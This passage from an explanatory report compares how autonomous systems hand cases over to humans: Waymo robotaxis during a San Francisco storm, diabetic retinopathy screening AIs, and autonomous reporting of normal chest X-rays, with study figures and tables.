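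Stopping is a poor choice for that second fallback if many cars do it at once. A hundred cars stopped on a ring road cause collisions and block ambulances, even if each car followed its rule correctly. Pulling over first would be safer, but the car has to be able to do so without help.

A storm flooded streets around San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo says it tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Having fewer cars on the road means fewer simultaneous requests for human help. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams.

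When remote help is slow, people at the scene have to step in. San Francisco Fire Department crews first try to direct a stopped robotaxi with hand signals. If that doesn't work, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker, and as a last resort they drive the car away themselves. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers for such encounters, but hand signals aren't dependable. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026, partly because they didn't always stay stopped when police signalled them to.

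The recall also shows how fast the fleet has grown. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would now cover 64 cars. After questioning seven companies, US senator Ed Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Retinal screening

Handover is much easier in medical screening, because a doctor usually has hours or days to look at a referred case. In 2018, US regulators approved IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and decides without a doctor whether a patient needs to see a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. In a trial with 900 patients, it caught 87.2% of people with the eye disease (its sensitivity) and cleared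 90.7% of people without it (its specificity).

A safe handover also requires the system to recognise photographs that are too poor to judge, because a doctor can't correct a case that the system never refers. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes an AI system that rarely did so at a health centre in India. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes (7.3%) impossible to grade, 21 of them because of cataracts. The AI flagged only 8% of the 50, or about four, and none of the cataract cases. It gave results for the other 46 or so eyes from photographs that a human wouldn't have relied on.

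The AI's diagnoses were also weaker than IDx-DR's were in its trial. The AI caught 78.9% of the cases that needed a referral and only 26.5% of those with swelling at the centre of the retina.

*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (October 2026) looked back at 1,051 patients. The DAIRET algorithm classified 74% as "not suspected" and missed none of the 25 patients who needed a referral, but with so few of these patients, its true sensitivity could be as low as 86.3%. The algorithm wasn't yet sending anyone home on its own, so the 74% is an estimate of the work it might save.

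### Normal chest X-rays

The numbers are larger for chest X-rays. Most screening X-rays show nothing wrong, and an AI system can report those as normal and leave the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 studies of such systems. Only the studies from Moscow and Singapore were prospective, meaning they followed new X-rays as they came in.

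| Study | X-rays | Decided alone | Abnormal X-rays passed as normal | Share of all abnormal X-rays | Share of those decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, prospective | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,090 |
| Singapore, prospective | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 | 2.4% | 1 in 20 |
| Emirates visa centres | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 3.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 33.3% | 1 in 1,000 |

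The Indian system shows why a single error rate isn't enough. It missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but these were so rare that only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it passed as normal was abnormal, which is comparable to Moscow's result. Most of the X-rays from Singapore's hospital patients were abnormal, so even a system that caught 97.6% of the abnormal ones was wrong about one in 20 of those it passed as normal.

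The Moscow figures look too good. They include no false alarms, and they imply that 45% of people at a routine check-up had an abnormal X-ray. Vasilev and colleagues themselves put the usual share at 1 to 20%. The study may have counted every X-ray sent to a radiologist as abnormal, which would explain this. The 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of 99.5% if the true share was 10%, and about 95% if it was 1%. The study and the review also appear to have the same lead author, so an independent repeat would be useful.

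The review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use. But in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain that United Kingdom law still requires a human to sign every report, although one product, from Oxipit, has European approval for autonomous use. They also explain that if developers tune the threshold so that the system catches more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, it recognises only 28 to 67% of the normal ones, and radiologists have to read the rest.

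### What made handovers easier

Nearly all the conditions made it easier for the X-ray systems to hand over to a person. The radiologist has the same image as the machine, reads similar images every day and doesn't have to answer within seconds. One patient's abnormal X-ray also doesn't make the next patient's more likely to be abnormal, except in an epidemic or when a scanner breaks. Delays still matter, as around 330,000 X-rays in the UK have been waiting more than 30 days for a report, but a queue of X-rays doesn't block the patients behind it the way a queue of robotaxis blocks a street.

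| | Time available | Information | Practice | Requests arriving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a Level 3 car | 5 to 15 seconds recommended | Driver may have missed what led to the request | Less, the more the car drives | Not a problem, with one driver per car |
| Remote agent | Usually prompt, but cars block traffic while they wait | One car's situation, not the whole jam | Daily | Power cuts, floods |
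| Radiologist | Hours or days | The same image | Daily, but fewer normal images | Rare |

Better information can make up for some of the missing time. In the meta-analysis of 51 studies, takeover alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times, and displays projected onto the windscreen with 14.8% shorter ones. For Waymo, the useful information was that the whole area had lost power, which no one could tell from a single car's request.

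Practice is harder to preserve, because people get less of it as automation improves. Nash and colleagues worry, without reporting measurements, that radiologists who see only suspicious X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never acquire it. The driving experiments offer some evidence against this, since people took control a full second faster the second time. But the second attempt usually came in the same session, so it doesn't show how well someone would cope after months of barely driving.

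The evidence on over-reliance is also indirect. Drivers took an average of 2.80 seconds to take over in studies with Level 3 or higher automation and 2.14 seconds with Level 2, and Zhang and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for other factors. Level 3 systems permit drivers to look away, so their slower response doesn't show misplaced trust. The difference is also much smaller than the 6-second buffer that studies recommend. With X-rays, over-reliance could instead lead radiologists to see problems that aren't there, and Nash and colleagues warn that a false alarm from the AI might bias them in this way.

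Nash and colleagues suggest sending radiologists a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has passed as normal. This would keep them in practice and reveal mistakes by the system that nobody would otherwise look for. In Moscow, a 5% selection would have given radiologists about 15,800 more X-rays to read and lowered the share the AI decided alone from 54.8% to 52.1%. Radiologists could have expected to find 14 or 15 of the 290 missed cases, which is enough to estimate the error rate but far too few to protect most of the affected patients.
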